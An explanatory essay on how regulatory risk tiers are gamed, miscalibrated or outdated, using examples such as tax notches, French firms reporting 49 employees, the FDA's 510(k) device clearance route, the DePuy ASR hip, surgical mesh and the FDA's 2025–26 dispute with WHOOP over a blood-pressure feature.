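# How risk tiers in medicine, finance and other regulated sectors have been gamed or miscalibrated, and what follows for AI oversight

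## What risk tiers are and how they fail

A risk tier is a category to which a rule assigns products, firms or activities, with stricter duties for categories presumed to be riskier. The maker of a bottom-tier product may only have to file a form before selling it, while the maker of a top-tier product may have to wait for government staff to examine and approve it. Regulators use tiers in many areas, including medical devices, banks, aircraft systems, building materials and food, and the European Union's AI Act now sorts AI systems into four tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers 2024) states the principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules".

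All of this depends on putting products in the right tier. A product is under-classified if its tier is lower than its actual risk warrants or lower than the rule, correctly applied, requires. The two can differ because a product can be in the tier the rule assigns and still be far more dangerous than others in that tier. In either case it escapes the scrutiny meant for products like it, and people may not notice for a long time because regulators check low-tier products least.

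### Why regulators use tiers

Regulators have more rules than they can enforce and more firms than they can visit. Black and Baldwin (2010) point out in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* that officials have therefore always had to choose where to look, and that a risk-based framework makes the choice explicit. Without one, officials can make odd choices. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, the legal scholar Julia Black recalled a legal services regulator that studied its own inspection patterns and found that staff spent most of the summer visiting firms by the seaside.

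The other reason for tiering is the burden of uniform rules. A uniform rule, Black said, is clear and easy to write, but it covers things that pose no real risk and can miss things that do. It also burdens firms of different sizes unevenly. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) showed that where compliance has economies of scale (a safety file may cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one), lighter rules for small firms can in some circumstances leave some people better off and nobody worse off. However, *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) argues that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. In its model, higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption threshold.

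The parts of a tiered system can be shown with an invented example. Suppose a country sorts fairground rides into two tiers by height, with the line at 10 metres. Height is the classification criterion, the measurable or described feature that decides the tier. The operator measures the ride, so this is self-classification, in which the regulated party decides its own tier, with or without telling the regulator. (The law could instead list ride types by name, or an official could do the measuring.) Each tier has its own duties. A ride under 10 metres needs a signed form, and a taller one needs a yearly examination by an independent engineer. For checks, a ministry inspector visits a few fairs each summer and measures the rides again. Finally, a rule for moving between tiers sets out when an operator must reclassify a rebuilt ride and whether the ministry can move a ride up after an accident.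 Ebers considers this kind of correction essential to risk-based regulation, since nobody can reliably assess a new technology in advance and some first classifications will turn out wrong.

### Four ways to land too low

Gaming means changing the product, paperwork, test or estimate to get a lower tier without a matching fall in risk. For example, the maker of a 10.4-metre ride might get a lower tier by sawing off the decorative crown to bring the height down to 9.9 metres, without changing the drop or the speed.

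Regulatory arbitrage is moving or restructuring an activity so that the same risk falls under lighter rules. For example, if a height rule covers only public fairs, an operator can avoid it by turning the fair into a private club and selling day memberships at the gate.

A tier system is miscalibrated when its cutoffs or weights don't match real risk, even if everyone applies them honestly. Suppose a rule puts amusement rides in the low tier unless they are taller than 4 metres, but most injuries happen on fast spinning rides, few of which are that tall. The rule would have put most of those rides in the low tier from the start.

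Drift occurs when a tier stays the same while the product, the market or the technology changes, so the gap between tier and risk grows. When the country adopted its rule, only tall rides were fast. Cheap electric motors later made low rides fast too, but nobody revised the height cutoff.

Gaming and arbitrage are intentional by definition. An operator who saws the crown off a ride, or founds a club at a fairground gate, does so to avoid heavier duties. This can still be legal, since the shortened ride really is 9.9 metres high and the club may be lawful. Miscalibration and drift can put a ride in the same wrong tier without any such intent, even when a scrupulous operator measures it accurately. The causes can also mix, as when a maker notices a badly drawn line and starts designing for the gap, but they need different remedies. Fining operators won't correct a criterion that measures the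 wrong thing, and an operator can still record a false height under a better one.

### The incentive at the line

In a tiered system, duties jump at the threshold between tiers. Economists call such a jump a notch. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, says a tax has a notch when a small change in behaviour suddenly changes what a person or firm owes. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes a notch from a kink, where the charge on each further unit rises but no lump sum falls due.

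Take a manufacturer whose product belongs in the higher tier, where testing and approval cost $2 million. The paperwork for the lower tier costs $0.2 million. If the regulator discovers the misplacement, the fine is $15 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost of under-classifying is

0.2 + (0.05 × 15) = $0.95 million,

which is less than half the cost of obeying. The manufacturer breaks even where 0.2 + 15*p* = 2, that is, at *p* = 0.12. Under-classifying stops paying only when the chance of discovery rises above 12%. A regulator stuck at 5% would need a fine above $36 million to get the same effect.

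The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputation and honesty, which also discourage cheating. It also leaves out repeated exposure. A 5% chance of being caught each year adds up to about 40% over ten years, which raises the expected cost of cheating to $6.2 million. But the calculation assumes that the manufacturer has to break the rule. If a lawful redesign gets the product under the threshold, there is no fine, and the redesign pays whenever it adds less than $1.8 million to the manufacturer's costs.

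Taxes have prompted many such redesigns. Slemrod distinguishes quantity notches, which depend on an amount such as income or floor area, from characteristic notches, which depend on the type of thing taxed. In Jerusalem, the municipal tax per square metre jumped for flats above 120 square metres, and Slemrod repeats a story that some people bought two smaller adjoining flats and knocked down the wall between them. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, and a new kind of motorcycle appeared with three wheels and benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and buyers could soon get a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

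When many firms respond to a notch in the same way, the result is bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or products just below a tier line. Not every firm in that group is a cheat. Kaplow points out that a firm that cuts its output to become exempt does more harm per unit, because the rule no longer restrains it, but also produces fewer units. The incentive to drop below the line can therefore be either weaker or stronger than is best for society.

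### Errors without cheating, and Goodhart's law

Risk tiers can also fail when every maker fills in every form truthfully. If 100 of 1,000 products are dangerous and the criterion catches 70 of them, the other 30 go into the low tier.

Suppose the criterion also sends 90 harmless products to the high tier. The low tier then holds 840 products, and the 30 dangerous ones make up about 3.6% of it. An inspector who draws 50 products from that tier at random should expect to find one or two dangerous ones, and has about a 15% chance of finding none. Fines would not improve these figures, because nobody has done anything wrong. The regulator can move the line between the tiers to catch more dangerous products, but then more harmless ones will go through an expensive examination. Or it can look for a criterion that tracks danger more closely.

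If the makers of 20 of the 70 caught products then find a way to get them into the low tier, that tier will hold 50 dangerous products. Accident records alone will not show which 20 the makers put there on purpose and which 30 the criterion missed.

A criterion that worked well at first can also get worse through use. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in the 1970s. A reliable statistical pattern is likely to break down when somebody starts using it "for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006). The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's, from 1997 (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*). In the fairground example, height may once have been a decent guide to danger. Once the ministry bases duties on height, makers have a reason to keep rides low and make them thrilling in other ways, which weakens the correlation between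 height and danger.

Goodhart's law covers honest error as well as gaming. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four kinds of failure. In regressional failure, the measure differs slightly from the goal, and the difference matters. In extremal failure, the relationship between measure and goal holds over the ordinary range but changes at the extremes. In causal failure, the two are correlated but the measure doesn't affect the goal, so improving the measure may leave the goal unchanged. Only adversarial failure involves someone deliberately gaming the measure.

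The expected damage depends on the size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* the goal and *ξ* the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge values of the goal, then *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top values of *M*. In a tier system, this would mean that among the products with the best safety scores, those with higher scores would tend to be less safe. A regulator will seldom know in advance which case applies.

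### The limits of risk-based regulation

Black and Baldwin wrote just after the credit crisis of 2007–9, which had badly damaged the reputation of risk-based regulation in Britain. Much of their criticism concerns regulators themselves. Officials can become attached to a historical set of risk indicators, which Black and Baldwin call "model myopia". The safest course for an individual official is to follow the framework, so a danger outside it gets no response. This is a good explanation of why drift persists even when someone on the staff has noticed it. The Hampton Review, a 2005 report on British inspection, had recommended a small amount of random inspection as a check. Black and Baldwin agree, but only if the inspectors depart from the usual assessment framework. Inspectors who use the usual checklist at a randomly chosen firm will mostly find the risks it already covers.

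A regulator that scores firms one at a time may also miss the combined risk from firms in low tiers. Each firm may pose a small risk, but the same failure repeated across hundreds of them can do great harm.

A high risk score also doesn't show where enforcement will reduce risk the most. Black and Baldwin imagine two companies, Millco and Scatterco. Millco presents 80 units of risk, which £5,000 of enforcement would reduce to 20. Scatterco presents 90 units, but the same spending would only reduce that to 70 because the company is disorganised and spread over many sites. A regulator that spent the £5,000 on Scatterco because of its higher score would achieve a third of the risk reduction possible at Millco.

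Reliance on firms' own controls is the problem most relevant to self-classification. Regulators rarely have the staff to do without it, and they generally lower a firm's risk score when they trust its management. But firms build their controls to serve their own aims of profit and survival. When Britain's Financial Services Authority wanted evidence that firms were selling people suitable investments, some firms offered customer satisfaction surveys. The authority objected that customers often cannot judge the advice they get. Supervisors also trust firms too easily. Some regulators compared earlier assessments with later events and found that their staff had routinely overrated the quality of management and controls by about 30%.

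Black and Baldwin want regulators to keep risk scoring, but to stop treating it as a mechanical solution and to use other strategies alongside it.

### How under-classification comes to light

The most direct evidence that a product was put in too low a tier is the harm it later causes, but this comes too late for the people harmed and is hard to interpret. Even a well-drawn low tier contains some dangerous products, so one accident is weak evidence that the tier was drawn badly. A year without accidents is also hard to interpret, since, as Black and Baldwin point out, the absence of a salmonella outbreak might reflect good inspection, pressure from retailers, or luck.

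Comparing two assessments of the same company can reveal gaming before anyone gets hurt. French companies take on extra duties at 50 employees, including a works council and profit-sharing, and far more companies declare 49 employees on their tax returns than 50. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each company's size from payroll records, which employers cannot easily falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Many companies had reached 50 employees but declared fewer. Under-reporting helped them avoid the extra duties. The share of companies with a works council, or trying to organise an election for one, jumped from about 25% to 60% where the *declared* size passed 49.

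At every size, only 10 to 20% of firms declared exactly the headcount that the researchers reconstructed, and many overstated it, so a mismatch alone was not evidence of gaming. The gaming showed in the pattern around the 50-employee threshold, where the share of firms under-reporting rose from about 50% to 70%. Firms of 50 were especially likely to leave out one employee and firms of 51 to leave out two, which brought both down to 49. Even a careful comparison cannot rule out miscalibration, though, because two assessors who apply the same bad criterion will agree.

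Bunching is easy to spot when the criterion is a number, but its cause can be misread. Economists had taken the French spike as a sign that firms refused to grow, and one estimate put the cost of the 50-employee rules at 3.4% of GDP. If many of those firms had grown and misreported their size, part of that loss never happened. In Finland, a threshold does seem to have held firms back. From 1973 to 2009, firms with annual capital depreciation above €50,500 paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms just below. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, estimate that the threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18% and employment in the affected firms by about 10%. The shortfall extended to firms more than eight times over the threshold, because a firm that holds back one year starts the next year smaller. Looking only for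 a cluster of firms just under €50,500 would have missed most of the effect. Jysmä and colleagues still list the French labour rules among the documented cases of stunted growth, so the cause of the French spike remains disputed.

Internal documents are the best evidence of intent, and so the best way to tell gaming from honest error. But they usually surface only after an investigation or lawsuit has begun, and people who expect outsiders to read their files write with that in mind. For example, when a European standard required device makers to reduce risks without weighing economic considerations, some consultants advised clients who still wanted to weigh costs to do it in "a separate document" (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*).

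Heavy penalties can make this worse. Black and Baldwin report an Australian lawyer's quip that firms complied with requests from a financial regulator that relied on close supervision, but called their lawyers when another that had turned to deterrence asked for something. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the $36 million fine needed to deter the manufacturer at a 5% chance of discovery could push that chance below 5%.

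## Medical devices in the United States: clearance by likeness to older devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices sold in the United States into three risk tiers, which Congress created in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Class I covers low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs, and Class III covers high-risk devices such as implantable pacemakers. The FDA assigns whole types of device to a class by regulation, and by 2014 it had written more than 1,800 of these regulations. That count comes from *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a detailed defence of the American system by a lawyer in the field.

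A Class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, typically with a clinical trial. The FDA also consults an advisory panel and inspects the factory. Most Class II devices instead go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA cleared 2,895 devices through 510(k) and approved 44 through PMA. About two-thirds of the devices that enter the market each year go through neither, because their types are exempt. Makers may judge for themselves whether a product belongs to an exempt Class I type, though the FDA can overrule them.

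Congress meant 510(k) to be a stopgap. The 1976 law put every new type of device in Class III until the FDA decided otherwise. This would have favoured firms whose products were already on sale, so the law let newcomers in on the same terms if their products matched older ones. But the FDA took 14 years to classify the existing types, most of the performance standards that Congress had planned for Class II never appeared, and 510(k) became the main route to market. In 1990 Congress gave it a firmer legal basis and stopped requiring makers to trace each comparison back to a device sold before 1976.

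### How a clearance works

The maker first chooses one or more predicates. An FDA reviewer then checks that the predicate is legally on the market and that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology is also the same, the reviewer can clear the device at that point.

If the technology differs, the reviewer asks whether the difference raises new kinds of safety questions. Shapiro gives an example from the FDA's guidance. An older device holds a patient's airway open from inside the throat, and a newer one does it by applying suction to the outside of the neck. They serve the same purpose, but the suction device pulls on nerves and blood vessels that the older one leaves alone, so the FDA would not treat them as equivalent.

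If there are no new questions, the maker supplies test data to show that its device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The data usually come from laboratory tests of properties such as strength and wear, and sometimes from animal studies. The FDA asks for clinical data in fewer than 10% of the submissions to its main device review office. A device that passes goes into its predicate's class and can serve as a predicate itself. One that fails stays in Class III unless the maker submits better data or persuades the FDA that the device, despite having no predicate, poses only a low or moderate risk.

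A new device is therefore classified by its likeness to an older one, called a predicate, which the maker proposes. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) point out in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* that a maker can even cite a device that another company has voluntarily recalled, provided the FDA has not formally removed it from the market and no court has ruled against it. Many predicates were never themselves assessed for safety and effectiveness.

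### How small differences add up

Each clearance compares a device only with its predicates. Suppose laboratory tests cannot detect an increase of 5% or less in an implant's failure rate, and each generation fails 5% more often than the last. Every generation would pass, but the tenth after the original would fail 63% more often than the original, and no reviewer would have compared the two. Real designs also improve between generations, so the failure rate may not keep rising, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to check.

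Researchers call this gradual change predicate creep. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, looked for it in the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in its ancestry, across 15 FDA product codes. The devices included ultrasonic cutting tools, freezing probes, a device coded as an operating table and another coded as a gauze sponge. Their method can show how far a chain of clearances moves from one kind of product to another, but not whether the robot is less safe than its ancestors.

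Makers can also take different features from different predicates, a practice known as splitting predicates. Each feature then has a precedent, but nobody may have tried the features together.

### The DePuy ASR hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, applied in 2004 to sell the ASR, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) on 5 August 2005, after 514 days. Innolitics' *DePuy ASR Modular Acetabular Cup System* reproduces the clearance file, which lists the device as Class III.

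A high-risk implant could take the lighter 510(k) route because types of device already on sale in 1976 could stay on it, even in Class III, until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required PMA applications. In 1990 Congress told the agency to finish making these decisions, but 19 types were still undecided at the end of 2012. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k), according to government auditors' figures cited in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*. PMA applications for the ASR's type of hip were not due until 18 May 2016, almost eleven years after the ASR was cleared.

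DePuy named four earlier clearances as predicates. Two covered its own Pinnacle metal-on-metal cups, one covered Wright Medical's Transcend hip, and one covered DePuy's Ultima heads and adapter sleeves. In the public summary, DePuy argued for equivalence in a single sentence, citing similar design, materials and intended use.

Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of the ASR XL, a version that the FDA cleared in July 2008, again without a clinical study. They found 95 devices going back more than five decades. The ASR XL combined three features that had each appeared in earlier hips but never together. Three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, were at the start of the chain. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), these had long since left the market because their recipients were much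 more likely to need a repeat operation.

The ASR's metal surfaces wore against each other and shed particles into the surrounding tissue and blood. Australia's joint registry, which records hip replacements and repeat operations on them (revisions), reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, according to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the ASR XL's five-year revision rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. *Metal Hip Device Implant Sold in EU After Rejected in U.S* (Akre, 2012) reports that surgeons had implanted the two versions of the ASR in about 93,000 people, roughly a third of them in the United States. If the 13% rate held for all of them, about 12,000 would have needed another operation within five years, compared with about 3,000 at the average rate. DePuy recalled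 the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in August 2010.

DePuy also wanted to sell a second version in the United States, for a procedure called resurfacing, and it did submit clinical data for this one. The FDA rejected it in August 2009 because the data were inadequate to establish safety and effectiveness, *The New York Times* reported in *Hip Implants US Rejected Sold Overseas* (2012). Both versions used the same metal cup, according to a later *Times* report. The FDA had therefore cleared one product for its likeness to older hips and refused a similar one after looking at clinical evidence. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of the two routes, but it is imperfect because by 2009 the FDA had reports from abroad that didn't exist in 2005. An application made in 2005 might have succeeded.

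Nothing in the clearance file suggests that DePuy gamed the tier. The company gave the correct class for the ASR and used a route that the law had left open. The device faced only the duties of a lower tier because officials had let a temporary exemption run for decades. Meier (2012), in *Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request*, reported that executives decided to phase out the implant and sell off the remaining stock only weeks after the FDA's letter. That decision raises questions about candour towards patients and surgeons, but it had no bearing on the hip's class.

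### Surgical mesh

Surgical mesh, a synthetic or biological sheet that supports weak tissue, was in Class II. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes that had each given rise to more than 100 later devices. It found no public clinical data for any of them. Two dated from before 1976, and six had no summary in the FDA's database despite a legal requirement to provide one. The summaries of the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results. The FDA may hold more data than it has published, but outsiders cannot check the evidence for these meshes.

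Surgeons had long used mesh to repair hernias before makers adapted it to treat pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, where it could erode into surrounding tissue and cause lasting pain. The mesh stayed in Class II despite the new use, which is an example of drift. In 2016 the FDA moved mesh for this use to Class III but left hernia mesh in Class II. In 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair because they had not provided adequate evidence of safety and effectiveness.

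### What the recall studies measure

Two cases are too few to show how often the FDA clears dangerous devices through 510(k), so researchers have turned to recalls. The FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite order from device classes, so Class I is the most serious. A Class I recall involves a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, while a Class II recall generally involves temporary or reversible harm, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026).

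Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined all 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. That percentage alone doesn't show that recalled predicates are dangerous, because it excludes devices that had recalled predicates but had no Class I recall themselves. The researchers therefore also examined the 265 later devices that had used 104 of the 156 as predicates. Compared with matched controls, devices built on predicates with Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

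A flaw passed from one device to the next would produce this result, but so would a family of devices that is hard to make safe, or a faulty part that forces one company to recall two generations at once. Matching reduces these problems but may not remove them.

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, using a text-extraction program to find their predicates. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had had a Class I or Class II recall. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have such a recall than devices whose predicates had none.

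But only about 280 of the devices (0.8%) had predicates that bad. Even if the predicates caused the whole difference, keeping those devices off the easy route to market would have prevented only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. Most clearances (93.9%) relied on predicates with no ongoing recall. A ban on recalled predicates would therefore leave most recalls unprevented, though it might still be worth having for the most serious ones, where Kadakia and colleagues found a much stronger link.

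Recalls are also a rough measure of harm. Eric Henry, an adviser to device companies, told Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, that "recall" covers corrections as well as withdrawals, and that a company may fix a predicate's fault before anyone bases a new device on it. Recalls depend on people reporting problems, and people have more chances to notice a problem with a widely used device. Recalls can also come late. The worldwide recall of the ASR came about three years after the first Australian warnings, and until then a study of American recalls would have counted it as sound.

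One well-known count found that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, involved devices from the 510(k) route. That is less than the route's share of devices that go through review, which is about 98%, though critics used the count against it. Thirteen of the 80 recalls involved Class III devices, like the ASR.

### The case for equivalence

Shapiro argues that comparison suits most devices because most develop in small steps. If one firm adds a feature to an existing device and proves it does no harm, the FDA can use that finding when a competitor adds something similar. Shapiro likens this to common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions. The alternative, a separate standard for each type of device, has already failed, and by 2014 the FDA had more than 6,300 product codes. A device that differs too much from its predicate can't be cleared by comparison and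 needs PMA.

On this view, the Class III devices cleared through 510(k) were a transitional problem, with no bearing on whether the route suits moderate-risk devices. That is a fair response to the ASR case but not to prolapse mesh, which was in Class II until the FDA itself moved it to Class III.

Shapiro also relies on the class as evidence of safety. By law, a device type belongs in Class I or II only if the controls for that class give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, so the same assurance should extend to a new product shown to fit the type. But Shapiro concedes that advisory panels generally made the early classifications by type, without looking closely at particular devices. If a panel put a type in too low a class in the 1980s, each later comparison repeats the mistake.

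The FDA defends the process largely by pointing to changes it has made. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the agency reports that it has barred 1,758 devices from use as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012. The average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages, and fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices have a Class I or II recall in any year. The increase in barred predicates shows a real change of practice, although the FDA clears more than 1,758 devices in a typical year. Page counts are weak evidence, since a long submission can still lack a clinical trial.

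The 2% figure does not really conflict with the 11.4% that Everhart and colleagues found. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) estimated that a 510(k) device has a 12.6% chance of a recall within nine years, or about 1.5% a year.

### Would a higher tier have helped?

Moving an under-classified device up a tier would not rule out recalls, since devices in the top tier are often recalled too. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that won premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had had a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) a Class I recall, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026).

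Dubin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 28,246 devices cleared through 510(k) with 310 approved through PMA, allowing for how long each had been on sale. At any given time, a PMA device was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have a first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have a first Class I recall.

These comparisons mix the effect of the review with the danger of the devices that undergo it, so they don't show that approval makes devices less safe. A pacemaker can kill in ways that a wheelchair usually can't, and the FDA watches approved devices more closely after they go on sale. To separate the effect of the review from the danger of the device, researchers would need similar devices that went through different routes. The two versions of the ASR are a rare example.

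The findings show that a trial before sale has limits. The trials behind Mooghali and colleagues' devices typically lasted six to nine months, while recalls came a median of 2.6 years after approval. Suppose DePuy had tested the ASR in 200 patients and an ordinary hip in another 200. At the registry's rates, surgeons would have had to redo about 26 of the ASR hips and 6 of the others within five years, a difference that would be hard to miss. If the failures came at a steady pace, they would have redone only about 4 and 1 in the first nine months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ardaugh and colleagues are more hopeful about what a trial would have found, because the difference was detectable in the Australian registry after nine months. But a national registry can draw on far more patients than a trial of this size.

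The quality of the trial may also matter. Of the devices tested without a control group, 33.3% later had a Class I recall, compared with 6.3% of those tested with one. These percentages are uncertain because the sample included only 20 such recalls. Still, even devices in the top risk tier can be poorly tested.

Makers can also change a device after approval through applications called PMA supplements, often with little or no new clinical data. Small differences can therefore accumulate in Class III devices much as they do along a chain of predicates. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall.

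Moving every 510(k) device up to PMA would also overwhelm the FDA. At 2013 volumes, it would have multiplied the number of approvals more than sixtyfold. The case for moving devices up is much stronger for particular types with a known problem, such as metal hips and prolapse mesh, and stronger still if someone keeps following the patients after approval.

### The proposal to replace 510(k)

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the American government on health, published a review of 510(k) that the FDA had requested. The review concluded that a finding of equivalence cannot establish that a device is safe and effective. It recommended phasing out 510(k) and replacing it with a system that combined review before sale with systematic monitoring afterwards.

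Only Congress, which created 510(k), can replace it, and it has not done so. A 2012 law lets the FDA change a device type's class by administrative order instead of a full regulation, which is quicker. In September 2023 the agency published three draft guidance documents on the 510(k) programme. One of them, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, recommends predicates without a design-related recall. Even if finalised, it would not be binding, so makers could still cite a recalled device. In early 2026 the document was still on the FDA's list of guidance "Under Construction". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year are AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

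The 510(k) route therefore remains the usual way through review. The FDA cleared about 48,000 devices between 2008 and 2023, or roughly 3,000 a year, according to *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026). They include AI-enabled devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls of these devices have tended to come soon after clearance and mostly involve products without clinical validation. Monitoring after sale, the other half of the Institute's plan, is also incomplete. In *Medical Device Recalls*, published in December 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on the FDA to fix weaknesses in how it oversees recalls.

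## Health software and wearables: tiers that depend on the maker's stated purpose

The FDA's Classes I, II and III apply only to products that count as medical devices. In American law, whether a product counts depends mostly on its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The same optical sensor can therefore be part of a regulated heart monitor or an unregulated fitness band, depending on what each company tells its customers.

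Wellness products in effect form a tier below Class I. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the device rules against other low-risk wellness products, such as a sleep tracker whose maker says that good sleep may reduce the risk of diabetes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sets out which products fall in which group. The FDA can start enforcing the rules against the second group by revising its guidance, but only Congress can change the statute that excludes the first.

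The maker of a wellness product classifies it itself, deciding that the rules don't apply and selling it without telling the regulator. The FDA can overrule that decision, and it judges intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. In principle, then, a company can't turn a medical device into a wellness product with a disclaimer. The wearable company WHOOP tested that principle in 2025.

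### The WHOOP dispute

SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* describes Blood Pressure Insights, a feature WHOOP added to its screenless fitness band in 2025. The user calibrates the band once with an ordinary blood-pressure cuff. Software then estimates the user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood-flow patterns during sleep. WHOOP said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. The company already had FDA clearance for a heart-rhythm feature, so it was familiar with the process for clearing a medical device.

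FDA officials met WHOOP twice in May 2025. In June the company replied that its blood pressure feature was wellness software, and on 14 July the agency sent a formal warning. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) argued mainly that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high and low blood pressure, so any product that estimates it has a diagnostic purpose, whatever its label. The FDA had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention hypertension.

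The FDA also cited WHOOP's website, which promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the app's display of the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge. WHOOP had published disclaimers, but the agency had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension and concluded that the disclaimers didn't work.

According to the letter, even a genuine wellness purpose would not have exempted the feature, because it was not low-risk. Someone with hypertension who gets a falsely low reading may put off treatment or dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so they may get no other warning before a stroke or kidney failure.

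WHOOP refused to switch the feature off, Bloomberg Law reported in August 2025 (*Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*). The dispute was politically awkward for the FDA because, less than a month before its letter, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). But clearance as a medical device was possible. Orrick's *Will FDA's Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025) contrasts WHOOP with its competitor Aktiia, whose cuffless blood-pressure monitor was cleared in July 2025.

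The FDA changed its policy on 6 January 2026. Its *General Wellness* (2026) allows a noninvasive wearable to show blood pressure or blood glucose without device review if the maker offers the figures only for wellness. The maker may not link the figures to diseases or diagnostic thresholds, claim medical-grade accuracy, or guide treatment. Figures that resemble clinical ones need validation. One of the FDA's examples is a wrist-worn product that tracks recovery and reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, much like WHOOP's band.

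The previous guidance, from 2019, did not address wearables of this kind, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*. But the FDA took a clear position in 2025, and Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the new policy departs from it.

The dispute ended on 17 June 2026. The FDA said in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". It cited the new guidance and the company's changes to the product and labelling.

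### What changed in the product and what changed in the rule

The known changes to the product are modest. A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that they included adjusting the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think it was classifying blood pressure clinically. The FDA's letter doesn't list the changes.

The rule changed much more than the product did. In July 2025 the FDA treated every blood-pressure estimate as inherently diagnostic, and it rejected the argument that a daily range differs from a live reading. Changing the dial alone would almost certainly not have satisfied the agency. Six months later, the same kind of estimate could count as a wellness feature.

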